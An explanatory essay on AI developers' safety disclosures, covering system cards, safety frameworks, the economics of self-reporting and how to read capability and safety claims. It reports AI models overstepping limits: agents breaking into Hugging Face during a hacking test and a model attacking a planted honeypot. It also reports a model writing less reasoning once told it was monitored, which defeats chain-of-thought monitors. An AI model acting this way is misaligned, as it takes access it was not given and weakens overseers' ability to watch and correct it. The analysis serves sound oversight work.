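# AI developers' safety disclosures: who can understand them, who can believe them, and what outside assessors add

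## What developers publish about safety and for whom

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The three leading ones in the United States are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These companies write a good deal about the dangers of their own products. When they release a major model, they publish a long report on what it can do, how they tested it and which safeguards they added. Between releases they publish standing policies, periodic risk assessments and incident reports. They also send some documents only to public authorities. Outsiders can try a released model, but they cannot see how it behaved in training or how staff use it inside the company. On those matters, most people have to rely mainly on what the developer tells them.

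### From the model card to the system card

The oldest of these documents is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained machine-learning model attach a one- to two-page record. Makers of electronic components already had standard datasheets, but machine learning had no equivalent, so people found faults late. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and her collaborators measured how much worse commercial face recognition systems did on darker-skinned women only after she found that such systems could not detect her face.

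A model card was meant to inform people about a model before they relied on it. It gives the developer's name, the version and date, the intended uses and the uses to avoid, the test data, the results for different groups of people, and some caveats. Readers can use the developer's name to infer possible conflicts of interest. The two sample cards covered a model that detects smiles in photographs and a model that detects toxic comments. Two pages were enough in large part because each model does only one thing.

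Developers adopted model cards unevenly. *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating the cards automatically, cites a large survey in which the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete, and it treats the problem as unsolved. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, reports similar gaps at the largest companies. Meta listed the training data for its LLaMA model by source, with percentages, but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". OpenAI declined to give even the size of GPT-4. Both companies cited the Mitchell paper as their template. Readers cannot tell from such gaps whether a company is withholding the information or does not have it.

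A system card covers more than a model card because it describes the model together with whatever surrounds it. Meta introduced the term in 2022 on the grounds that a model rarely works alone, and that the same image classifier might help to remove harmful pictures in one product and to recommend pictures in another. OpenAI told NTIA that use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse belong in a system card. Developers have never fully separated the two terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a list of corrections, including a change from "model card" to "system card" on page 13.

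Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 ran to 212 pages, according to the blogger ypyl (2026) in *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*. The card for Opus 4.7, published two months later, ran to 232, according to another blogger, kingjinsight, who divides its contents into nine domains and thinks each could be a paper of its own. In the card for the earlier Opus 4.5, dave-engineer (2025) notes in *claude opus 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's account of a single worrying example of deception fills pages 75 to 80. That is three times the length Mitchell and her co-authors had in mind for a whole card. OpenAI writes less, and the blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, found its card "stingy" beside Anthropic's "giant doorstops". OpenAI also publishes on a website with a separate page for each topic. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has pages on users under 18, mental health, invented facts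 and whether the model obeys restrictions, among many others.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports on help with chemical and biological weapons, the model's ability to do AI research, cyberattacks, harmful requests, and the model's conduct as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Some of the findings are unfavourable, including that Opus 5.5, with the usual production safeguards off, refused malicious security requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison.

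### The documents around the card

Much of a system card makes sense only alongside the developer's safety framework, a public policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. The company writes the framework before the models it governs and revises it occasionally. The framework relies mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's rating of Opus 5.5 as "CB-1" rather than "CB-2" means that the model can help with known chemical or biological weapons but falls short of the company's standard for novel ones. OpenAI uses different labels. Its card for its November 2026 models, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. Readers who have not seen the frameworks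 will not know what either company has committed to do at these ratings, or whether OpenAI's "High" is comparable to any level on Anthropic's scale.

A risk report, published periodically, sets out a developer's argument about the total risk from all its models and practices, not just from a single release. In its card for the models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the reasoning. That report had attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The fuller explanation can also come out after the card. Anthropic was already correcting the Opus 4.6 card on 6 February 2026, four days before it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by that model.

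Social media companies have published recurring reports for longer than AI developers have, and their record is a warning about voluntary reporting. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues) traces the practice to 2010, when Google first disclosed how often governments asked it to remove content or hand over information. Six companies published such reports in 2012, and 88 technology companies had done so by 2021. After that, new voluntary reporting from the major platforms fell steeply, and X stopped updating its transparency page. The platforms also largely chose what to count and how.

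In an incident report, a developer, sometimes with an outside investigator, explains what went wrong, how it happened and what has changed since. Misuse reports are similar, but cover cases where a customer is at fault. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September 2026 Threat Intelligence Report, in which a surveillance system in Mali monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic writes these misuse reports for governments, security teams and rival developers who may encounter the people behind the misuse.

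Most readers never see regulator filings, the reports that a law or an official code requires developers to submit to a public authority, often in confidence. NTIA gives the example of information about large training runs, and it justifies confidentiality on the grounds that some details are safe only with recipients who can protect them.

### Four readers, four decisions

Mitchell and her co-authors expected model cards to have several kinds of reader, from engineers to people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy. Four groups have the most to decide about frontier models.

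A developer's managers and directors decide whether to train a model, release it or stop. They can demand the raw results, but few of them will have run the tests, so they too depend on somebody's summary. Regulators and the legislators who empower them decide whether to enforce a rule, open an investigation or write a new law.

Consumers and business customers deciding whether to use a product need to know how well it will work in their own circumstances. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024) describes an employer who wants AI help with hiring and has to find out whether the data behind the system resemble the firm's applicants. The developer may be unable to say, since it often knows little about where customers will use its model.

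The public decides whether to trust the industry, protest against it or vote for someone who will restrain it. A customer can stop using a product, but people who worry about an engineered epidemic, or whose job applications go through a system they have never heard of, don't have that option.

These readers want different facts. Accountants call information "material" when leaving it out could change the decisions of a report's intended readers. Allison-Hope and Wallace apply that idea to AI, saying that a model's score on a standard test may help a researcher or a customer but will probably mean little to a policymaker. They doubt that any single report could satisfy everyone. Researchers at Berkeley had already complained to NTIA that long cards "are not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities". New models also keep adding to the amount there is to read. TecAdmin's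 *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from four companies between 9 and 18 November.

### Interpretable and credible

Two tests apply to each of these documents. A disclosure is *interpretable* if its intended readers can work out what it means for the decision they face. It is *credible* if they have good reason to believe it, given what its author gains by being believed.

In a hypothetical example, a company writes, "Our new model gives no meaningful help to an untrained person who wants to grow a dangerous virus." A legislator can immediately see that, if the claim is true, this model gives no reason to pass an emergency law. But she has little reason to believe it, because the company profits if she does, decided for itself what "meaningful" means, and offers no test to support the claim.

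Now suppose she reads the same claim in a report from a university laboratory that took no money from the company and was free to publish whatever it found. The laboratory reports that untrained volunteers scored 0.42 on a scale of virology skill with the model's help and 0.39 without it. She has decent grounds to accept those figures, but she cannot tell whether 0.42 is close to a working virus or far from one, or whether a gap of 0.03 should worry her. This version is credible to her but not interpretable, the reverse of the first. A virologist might interpret it easily, so whether a disclosure is interpretable depends on the reader.

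Experienced readers have the same difficulty with real cards. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had teams of specialists attempt biology projects with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for results produced with Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model stayed below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the conclusion but still wanted to know what number would have changed it.

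### Publishing and communicating

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, that more disclosure would not restore trust. Her subject was British public life, where schools, hospitals and ministries were publishing more than ever but hearing that nobody trusted them. In her view, deception damages trust, and openness removes secrecy but does little to reduce deception. Openness can even make matters worse, since people who know that every word will become public learn to write blandly or distort the truth. Readers also face large amounts of unsorted information, so they need somebody to sort it and a reason to trust whoever does. She thought people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source and check it in some way.

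Her evidence that trust had fallen was thin, and she doubted it herself, since people who tell pollsters that they mistrust the water companies still drink tap water. But her argument doesn't depend on the polls. A later philosophical paper, *Transparency is Surveillance* (2021), goes further, arguing that experts who must explain themselves to the public end up concealing their real reasons and inventing presentable ones. If that applies to AI companies, a safety team might come to prefer tests that are easy to explain over those that find the most problems.

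There is a good case on the other side. During a deadly outbreak of *E. coli* that began in Germany in May 2011, scientists released a draft of the bacterium's genome for anyone to use. Specialists assembled it within a day, filed two dozen analyses within a week, and produced results in time to help contain the outbreak. The Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012) tells the story in favour of openness, and O'Neill sat on the working group that wrote it. But those readers had the skill and the tools to act on what they received, and the group drew the conclusion that mere disclosure has very little value. It asked for "intelligent openness", with four conditions:

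- *Accessible*: people can find the data. A confidential filing fails this for the public, by design.
- *Intelligible*: those who want to scrutinise the data can follow them, which usually takes different versions for different audiences.
- *Assessable*: readers can judge whether a claim rests on evidence or speculation, whether its authors are competent, who paid for the work and what else might have swayed them.
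- *Usable*: others can put the data to their own purposes, with enough background to do so properly.

An interpretable disclosure has to be accessible, intelligible and usable for a particular decision. A credible disclosure also has to be assessable, but that is not enough, because a reader may assess a report carefully and conclude that it should not be believed. In *an intelligently open enterprise* (2012), a member of the working group put the cost of preparing data properly at 1 to 10 per cent of research funding, and added that large-scale disclosure does not usually meet these four conditions.

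The Royal Society, whose motto means "take nobody's word for it", also conceded that only an expert can really judge whether a scientific source is competent. Everyone else, including scientists from other fields, relies on peer review. A developer can publish a system card without peer review, so readers who cannot check its claims themselves need help from someone else.

A *rater* scores or explains developers mainly from public documents. Bommasani and colleagues did this when they scored ten developers for transparency. An *assessor* tests a developer's claims using models, data, records or staff that the public cannot access. According to thezvi, the research group METR did this when it examined an early, stronger version of the model that Anthropic later released as Mythos 5.2.

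## Why a company's report about itself is hard to believe

Economists studied this problem long before anyone wrote a system card. In their usual example, a seller knows how good a product is and a buyer doesn't. What the buyer can learn from the seller's claims depends mostly on whether the buyer can check them. Developers' safety documents contain some claims that readers can check and others that they can't, sometimes in the same sentence.

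### Claims nobody can check

Economists call statements "cheap talk" when they take no money or effort to make and the listener cannot verify them. Such statements may well be true. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker knows something the listener needs to know, but the two want somewhat different responses to it. In their model, the speaker divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

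Suppose a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. A regulator wants to give the model exactly as much freedom as its safety warrants, so a model at 0.5 would get 0.5. The developer always wants 0.1 more. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer of a model at 0.5 would report 0.6. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would start adding 0.2, and soon the regulator could no longer tell from the figures how safe the model was.

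The regulator can still believe a less precise report. Suppose the developer says "low" if the model's safety is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, and the regulator responds with the middle of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. If the model's safety is exactly 0.3, the developer wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Below 0.3 it does better with "low", and above 0.3 with "high", so it tells the truth.

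If the developer wants 0.05 more than the regulator does, it can use three messages, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. If it wants 0.25 more, no message conveys anything. Game theorists call this babbling. The listener ignores what the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to say one thing rather than another. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. A speaker who wants exactly what the listener wants can reveal everything. When one side's gain is the other's loss, the listener gains nothing by listening.

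AI developers are somewhere in between, depending on the claim. Their interests overlap a good deal with the public's on the worst outcomes, since no developer wants thieves to copy its most valuable model or wants its product to start an epidemic. Their interests diverge over how much delay to accept to make such an outcome slightly less likely, because most of the losses from waiting would fall on the company, while most of the harm would fall on other people. The claim that a model is safe enough to release now is a judgment about that trade-off. A legislator learns nothing from hearing it if the company would say the same about any model it wanted to sell.

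### Claims that readers can check

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) consider a seller who can stay silent or be vague but cannot lie, because buyers can check his claims. They find that such a seller ends up revealing everything, good or bad, a result economists call unravelling.

Suppose five developers have models with safety grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and no two share a grade. Each developer has a certificate of its grade that anyone can check, and can show it for free. Readers know that the five grades exist but not who has which. At first nobody shows a certificate, so readers assume each developer is a 3, the average. The developer with grade 5 then shows its certificate, because doing so raises readers' estimate of it from 3 to 5. The average of the remaining four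 falls to 2.5, which gives the developer with grade 4 more reason to show its certificate too.

| Grades still silent | Readers' estimate of a silent developer | What the best silent developer gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The developer with grade 4 wouldn't wait for others to disclose first, since it gains by disclosing from the start, but the order doesn't change the outcome. Only the worst developer has nothing to gain by disclosing, so readers know from its silence that it is the worst.

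Grossman showed that this works even without competition between sellers. In his example, a monopolist sells boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Milgrom called this attitude "extreme skepticism". Buyers this skeptical need only a law against lying, not one that forces sellers to disclose. If AI worked the same way, the public could treat every missing safety test as a failed one, and developers would hurry to publish any result better than a failure.

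That would be a very easy solution, but it depends on conditions that AI developers and their readers mostly don't meet. One, which Milgrom acknowledged, is that the buyer can verify both each fact the seller reports and the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." Nobody outside an AI developer can verify that second statement about a system card.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. This inference works if the buyer knows how much the seller left out. Suppose a company runs forty safety tests, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and reports the best ten. Those ten will average about 0.87, although all forty average 0.5. Readers who know about the other thirty can allow for them, but readers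 who think there were only ten tests will badly overrate the model.

### When a company may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price if released but would not change the firm's future earnings. As Smith presents the argument in a Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a manager may not have the information. A manager with no forecast cannot prove that he has none, so a manager with a bad forecast can stay silent and appear to have none.

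To see how much this matters, take safety as a number between 0 and 1 again, with every value equally likely, and suppose that each developer has a 50 per cent chance of having no evidence about its own model. Call the cut-off T: developers with evidence publish it if their model's safety is above T and hide it if it is below. The silent developers are then a mixture. Half of all developers have nothing to show, and their models average 0.5. A further share, T/2, have evidence and are hiding it, and their models average T/2. Readers who know all this will estimate a silent developer's safety as

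(½ × ½ + T/2 × T/2) ÷ (½ + T/2)

A developer at the cut-off must do equally well whether it publishes or stays silent, so this estimate must equal T. That gives T² + 2T = 1, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

About 71 per cent of developers therefore say nothing, and roughly three in ten of those are hiding evidence. Their models average 0.21, but readers rate them at 0.41, about twice the true figure. Developers that really have no evidence are underrated, because their models average 0.5 and readers rate them at 0.41 too. That rating is the best estimate anyone could make from silence, and it is right on average across the silent developers, but readers still can't tell the two groups apart.

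A small amount of missing evidence is enough to produce this effect. If only 10 per cent of developers lack evidence, the cut-off is still 0.24. If only 1 per cent do, it is 0.09. Even when innocent reasons for not reporting are that rare, developers can stay silent about the worst 9 per cent of the models they have evidence about.

A company that reports no result from a safety test may be hiding a bad one, but it may also never have run the test, or the test may have been inconclusive. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose test is sometimes inconclusive announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, so that buyers may suppose the test was inconclusive. A developer that tests its model with only a few biology students could easily do the same, because such a small trial may well be inconclusive.

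Dye's model assumes that chance determines whether a manager has information. This understates AI developers' control over what they learn, because they largely choose which tests to run and how hard to push their AI systems in them. A company that suspects a bad result can decide not to look for it, then truthfully write that it has no evidence of danger.

### Costs, and readers who trust silence

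Publishing evidence also has a cost, and even a modest one stops the unravelling early. In the table above, the developer with grade 2 gains only half a grade by disclosing. If disclosure costs three-quarters of a grade, that developer stays silent, while the developer with grade 3 still publishes. On the scale from 0 to 1, if every developer has evidence and publishing costs 0.1, everyone below 0.2 stays silent. The cut-off is always twice the cost, so nobody publishes once the cost reaches 0.5.

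Publishing safety information takes staff time and gives useful hints to rivals, as it would in other industries. It also carries risks specific to AI. For example, a full account of how testers got round a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. This is a good reason to withhold the details, so a company can also cite it when its real reason is embarrassment.

The readers discussed so far have all been good at reasoning about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether real people are. In their laboratory experiments, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The experimenters also asked both players what they believed, to compare each player's choices with their expectations.

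The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Receivers acted in line with their own beliefs, but without repeated feedback, many were not suspicious enough of withheld information.

Suppose half of all readers assume that any of the five developers that stays silent is average, a 3, while the other half work out what silence implies. Suppose also that each developer cares about readers' average opinion of it. If the developers graded 1 and 2 both stay silent, the careful readers rate each of them 1.5, so the average opinion of each is 2.25. The developer graded 2 would get only a 2 by showing its certificate, so it stays silent, and the trusting readers overrate the silent pair by an average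 of 1.5 grades.

People who read disclosures for a living are probably warier than the receivers in this laboratory game. Buyers who keep opening unlabelled boxes and finding no apples will also learn to distrust a missing label. But people who read system cards seldom find out what a developer left out, so they get little of the feedback that would teach them how suspicious to be.

### What can make a self-report believable

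None of this means that a company needs somebody else to vouch for everything it says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and checkable disclosure as two extremes of a continuum. A company can make its statements about itself more believable in four main ways:

- readers can check them cheaply;
- it will pay a penalty if they are false;
- it has a reputation to lose;
- it does something that would be too expensive if they were false.

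Outsiders can easily check claims about the everyday behaviour of a model that is already on sale. If a developer writes that its chatbot refuses to produce ransomware, anyone with an account can ask for some. Checking is much harder when a claim concerns events in training or a model that only staff can use, or when testing it takes specialist knowledge. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who would need to put a patient through four years of medical school to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor could save time by saying "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but that gives the patient nothing definite to check. A claim that a model gives "no meaningful help" with a virus is too vague to check for the same reason.

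Where a law penalises false statements, the penalty is most effective against precise claims about the past. An investigator with access to the records could check the claim "We finished this test before release and the model scored 12 per cent." "We believe that the risk is low" is much safer for a company to write, because an investigator would have to prove what the company believed. Penalties may therefore make companies both more truthful and vaguer.

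Reputation depends on repeated dealings. The classic treatment is Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). As Rasmusen summarises it in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989), sellers keep quality high to protect the profit they expect on future sales. This requires buyers to find out when quality is low. A business whose coding assistant breaks its software in the first week will notice and switch to another, so a developer has good reason to be careful about what it promises such customers.

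Claims about catastrophes don't get this kind of correction. A developer whose models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 99 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years. A developer whose models have a 1 in 100 chance each year still has about a 90 per cent chance. Ten years without a disaster therefore hardly distinguishes the two, although the second is ten times as dangerous. And if a disaster does happen, it will be too late for customers to punish anyone usefully by leaving.

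The remaining way to make a claim believable is a costly signal, an action that is profitable for a company only if its claim is true. Grossman's example is a warranty. Buyers cannot easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, and a manufacturer that promises to pay for breakdowns will lose money on bad cars. A lawyer can offer something similar by charging $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. An AI developer could credibly promise to compensate a business for measurable losses caused by the developer's software agent. But a promise to pay for the damage from an epidemic would be worth very little, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns and most of the victims would never have been its customers.

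Delaying a release is often suggested as a signal of safety because it means giving up revenue, but it is credible only if a developer with an unsafe model wouldn't find the delay worthwhile too. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $400 million to a developer and a three-month delay costs it $300 million in sales. The delay would be worthwhile even if the model were unsafe, so readers can't tell from the delay whether the model is safe. Now suppose the developer uses those three months for a limited public trial, in which users would expose an unsafe model half the time and destroy the reputation. For a developer with an unsafe model, the expected value of the reputation falls to $200 million, which is less than the delay costs, so only a developer with a safe model would still find the delay worthwhile.

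If a developer reports that its model got around the limits placed on it, and delays release to work on the problem at the expense of several months' revenue, it is unlikely to be exaggerating the problem, so readers can reasonably believe the finding. The delay is much weaker evidence that the eventual fix works, and some delays happen for more ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

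### Companies that publish bad news about themselves

One objection is that AI developers do publish unflattering results. Anthropic, for example, reported that it had raised its estimate of misalignment risk and that Opus 5.5 had a poor refusal rate. Anthropic ran the refusal test with the production safeguards off, so ordinary customers could not have measured that rate, and Anthropic can't have published it merely because they were about to find it.

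Smith tells his students that managers in ordinary companies often disclose bad news. He cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who estimated that models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often this happens. The models assume that managers care only about the current share price, but managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear a lawsuit for withholding bad news. AI developers plausibly have both motives, so it would be wrong to assume that everything they publish is flattering. A damaging finding also deserves more belief than a reassuring one from the same company, since the company has less reason to invent it.

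That belief should probably not extend very far to the rest of the document. In the worked version of Dye's case, a developer whose model scores a below-average 0.45 publishes the result because readers would otherwise rate the model at 0.41. Any developer with evidence of a 0.45 would do the same, including one that would have hidden a 0.2. So a report with some disappointing results is what one would expect from a self-interested company that hides its worst ones.

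The same disclosure can be bad news to one reader and good news to another. A finding that a model can break into well-defended networks will alarm a legislator, but an investor will see it as evidence that the company has built something powerful. Smith describes a similar conflict in ordinary markets, where news of strong demand pleases a firm's shareholders but also attracts competitors. Before giving a company credit for an admission, readers need to ask who else was meant to hear it and whether that audience would have considered it bad news.

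An admission would count for more if the company had promised, before it ran the test, to publish the result whatever it was. Readers would then know that a result should exist, so they would again hold silence against the company, as Grossman and Milgrom supposed. Readers would still have to take the company's word that it had run the test properly.

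## How to read a safety claim in a system card

A company can run a test properly, publish the result and still claim too much for it. A conclusion such as "this model does not need stronger safeguards" depends on several steps. Staff imagine a way the model could do harm, decide how capable it would have to be to do it, choose a test, try to get the model's best performance, score it and compare the score with a reference point. They then add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A mistake at any step can make the conclusion wrong, even if the company reports every number accurately.

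Two claims from 2026 make good examples. The first is Anthropic's judgement in September that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In November it made the same judgement about the newer Mythos 5.2, after a study that compared the two models. The second claim, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is that Astra is better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within the limits of its task. OpenAI has since published a card for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the September card includes outside testers' findings next to OpenAI's own, and the findings don't all agree.

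### The scenario and the threshold

A threat scenario specifies who might cause harm, with what resources, and how. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's public evidence on Mythos 5.1, describes the CB-2 scenario as a well-resourced team using a model in place of the extremely specialised experts it would otherwise need. A claim that a model has not reached CB-2 therefore does not cover an amateur trying to copy a known weapon. Anthropic covers that case with CB-1, which it treats Opus 5.5 as having reached.

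In OpenAI's scenario, nobody intends harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on very hard problems from a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wanted to know whether Astra would also attack systems it had no permission to access if it got stuck on a similar problem.

Readers need enough detail about a scenario to notice what it leaves out, but for biological scenarios they usually get just an outline. OpenAI, for example, worked through three biological scenarios in depth, each with a different pathogen and attacker, but shared the details only with selected outsiders.

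The threshold's exact wording matters more than its label. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, describes in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* how Anthropic had reworded CB-2 by May 2026. The earlier wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the later wording, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. But a model could help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist, and in June Anthropic described Mythos 5 in roughly those terms. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

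Whether a developer says a model has crossed a threshold also depends on how it treats inconclusive evidence. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra. By the release on 3 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Its experts had watched Astra build a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some protections, but Astra then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Irregular, a security firm that also tested Astra, saw it exploit browsers and phones but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company that required every tester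 to agree could have concluded from the same evidence that Astra did not meet the threshold. No measurement up to this point settles the matter, and OpenAI chose both the wording of the threshold and the burden of proof.

### The test and the effort put into it

To test whether Astra stays within its task, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems, in which a model proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. It then planted a second hidden text as a trap, or honeypot, in the surrounding infrastructure, where the model was not supposed to look. Reaching this text takes about as much work as solving one of the easier problems, so a model that keeps failing at its real task has a tempting shortcut. OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards to observe the model's own behavior.

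This test is close to its scenario. Tests for CB-2 can't get that close and have to use stand-ins, because no company will ask a team to build a novel weapon and see whether it succeeds. MCNAIR notes that the newest automated CB-2 test, in which the model designs RNA sequences, dated from May. It also points out how heavily the assessment depends on labour-intensive studies with people.

OpenAI has the same difficulty with its level for novel biological weapons. In one of its tests, the model predicts how single changes to a well-studied human protein affect what the protein does. A model could do very well on this test and still be of little use to a weapons designer, and perhaps a model could do badly and still be useful. Readers need to know why OpenAI thinks skill at the test is correlated with skill at the dangerous task.

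Some faults in a test don't show up in the scores. In a test that OpenAI has retired, the model had to identify which proteins in groups of five bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the model that each group contained exactly one such protein, but staff reading the transcripts found that some interim versions of the model had inferred this from an identifier that included the phrase "single_true".

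Elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability, can reverse a conclusion. One of OpenAI's tests of practical laboratory knowledge has 60 multiple-choice questions and a threshold of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had refused many questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, to be cautious, the score rose to 90 per cent. Leaving them out gives about 86 per cent, also above the threshold.

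A low score can have other causes. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes that model's relative weakness in cyberattack and biology partly to Anthropic's avoiding the relevant training. Such a model really is less capable, at least until somebody trains it further, whereas one that scored low because of poor instructions or too little time only looks less capable. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know which prompts and tools the testers used, how many attempts they allowed and how much computing power they used, but they usually get only a sentence or two. OpenAI writes that it tried various methods, including different prompts and supporting software "where relevant", and warns that better methods might bring out more ability.

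### The result and what to compare it with

At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. These measurements compare Astra with a model that behaved very badly. In another test, which begins just after the model meets a warning or an access restriction, Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI can truthfully call that a large improvement, but Astra still looked for a way round in almost one run in five.

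A model's test score often means more alongside human scores. Astra scored about 56 per cent on 322 virology questions from the nonprofit SecureBio, while 36 expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on SecureBio's test. Readers should still ask how the testers chose the experts, how long the experts had and whether they had any reason to try hard.

The most informative published figures for CB-2 are the graders' estimates from November. They estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Opus 5.5. A reader would want to know how far the graders disagreed and whether they knew which model had helped. Even perfect estimates would not settle whether a model had reached CB-2, because no number of days corresponds to replacing a world-leading specialist, so Anthropic had to decide whether 8.4 days was a lot. The graders' estimates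 are the last step that could be called measurement. The statement "Opus 5.5 has not reached CB-2" is a judgement by the company that sells the model.

### Safeguards and the risk that remains

A model's rating also determines its safeguards. Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, as CB-1 and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. If a company rates a model too low, customers get it with weaker protections than the company's policy intends. Readers need to know whether a test ran with the safeguards on, how well the safeguards withstood people trying to defeat them, and which customers are exempt from them.

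OpenAI at first gave only a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. It also runs a second AI system that monitors Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI tested this kind of monitoring by telling Astra to attack the honeypot. A monitor that could see everything caught every successful attack. So did one that saw only the chain of thought, until OpenAI told Astra that it was being watched. Astra then wrote down much less of its reasoning, sometimes none, and that monitor missed many more attacks.

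OpenAI acknowledged that Astra had become harder to monitor but released it on the grounds that it was better behaved. Astra may be better behaved, but some of the evidence for this depends on the monitoring. In the largest comparison, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with both Sol and Astra and had a monitor flag serious misconduct based on the chain of thought. Sol received 73 flags and Astra 34. Since Astra reveals less in its chain of thought, some of the drop could be misconduct that the monitor missed. The honeypot result doesn't have this weakness, because an attack on the planted system is an observable action.

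*Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that since February 2026 the company's framework has put less weight on tests that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk. This may lead to better decisions, since no single flawed test can settle the question, but it also gives outsiders fewer places to catch a mistake.

### What a clean result can rule out

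How much "no failures" shows depends on the number of trials, although people tend to read it as "does not fail". If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials is (1 − p)^100. For a model that fails 1 per cent of the time, that chance is 37 per cent, so a clean result would be quite ordinary. For a model that fails 3 per cent of the time, it is just under 5 per cent.

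Statisticians usually set the limit at the failure rate that would produce a clean result only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a model has no failures in 100 trials, its failure rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as about 3 per cent, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 1,000 trials give a limit of 0.3 per cent. To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a company would need about three million trials without a failure.

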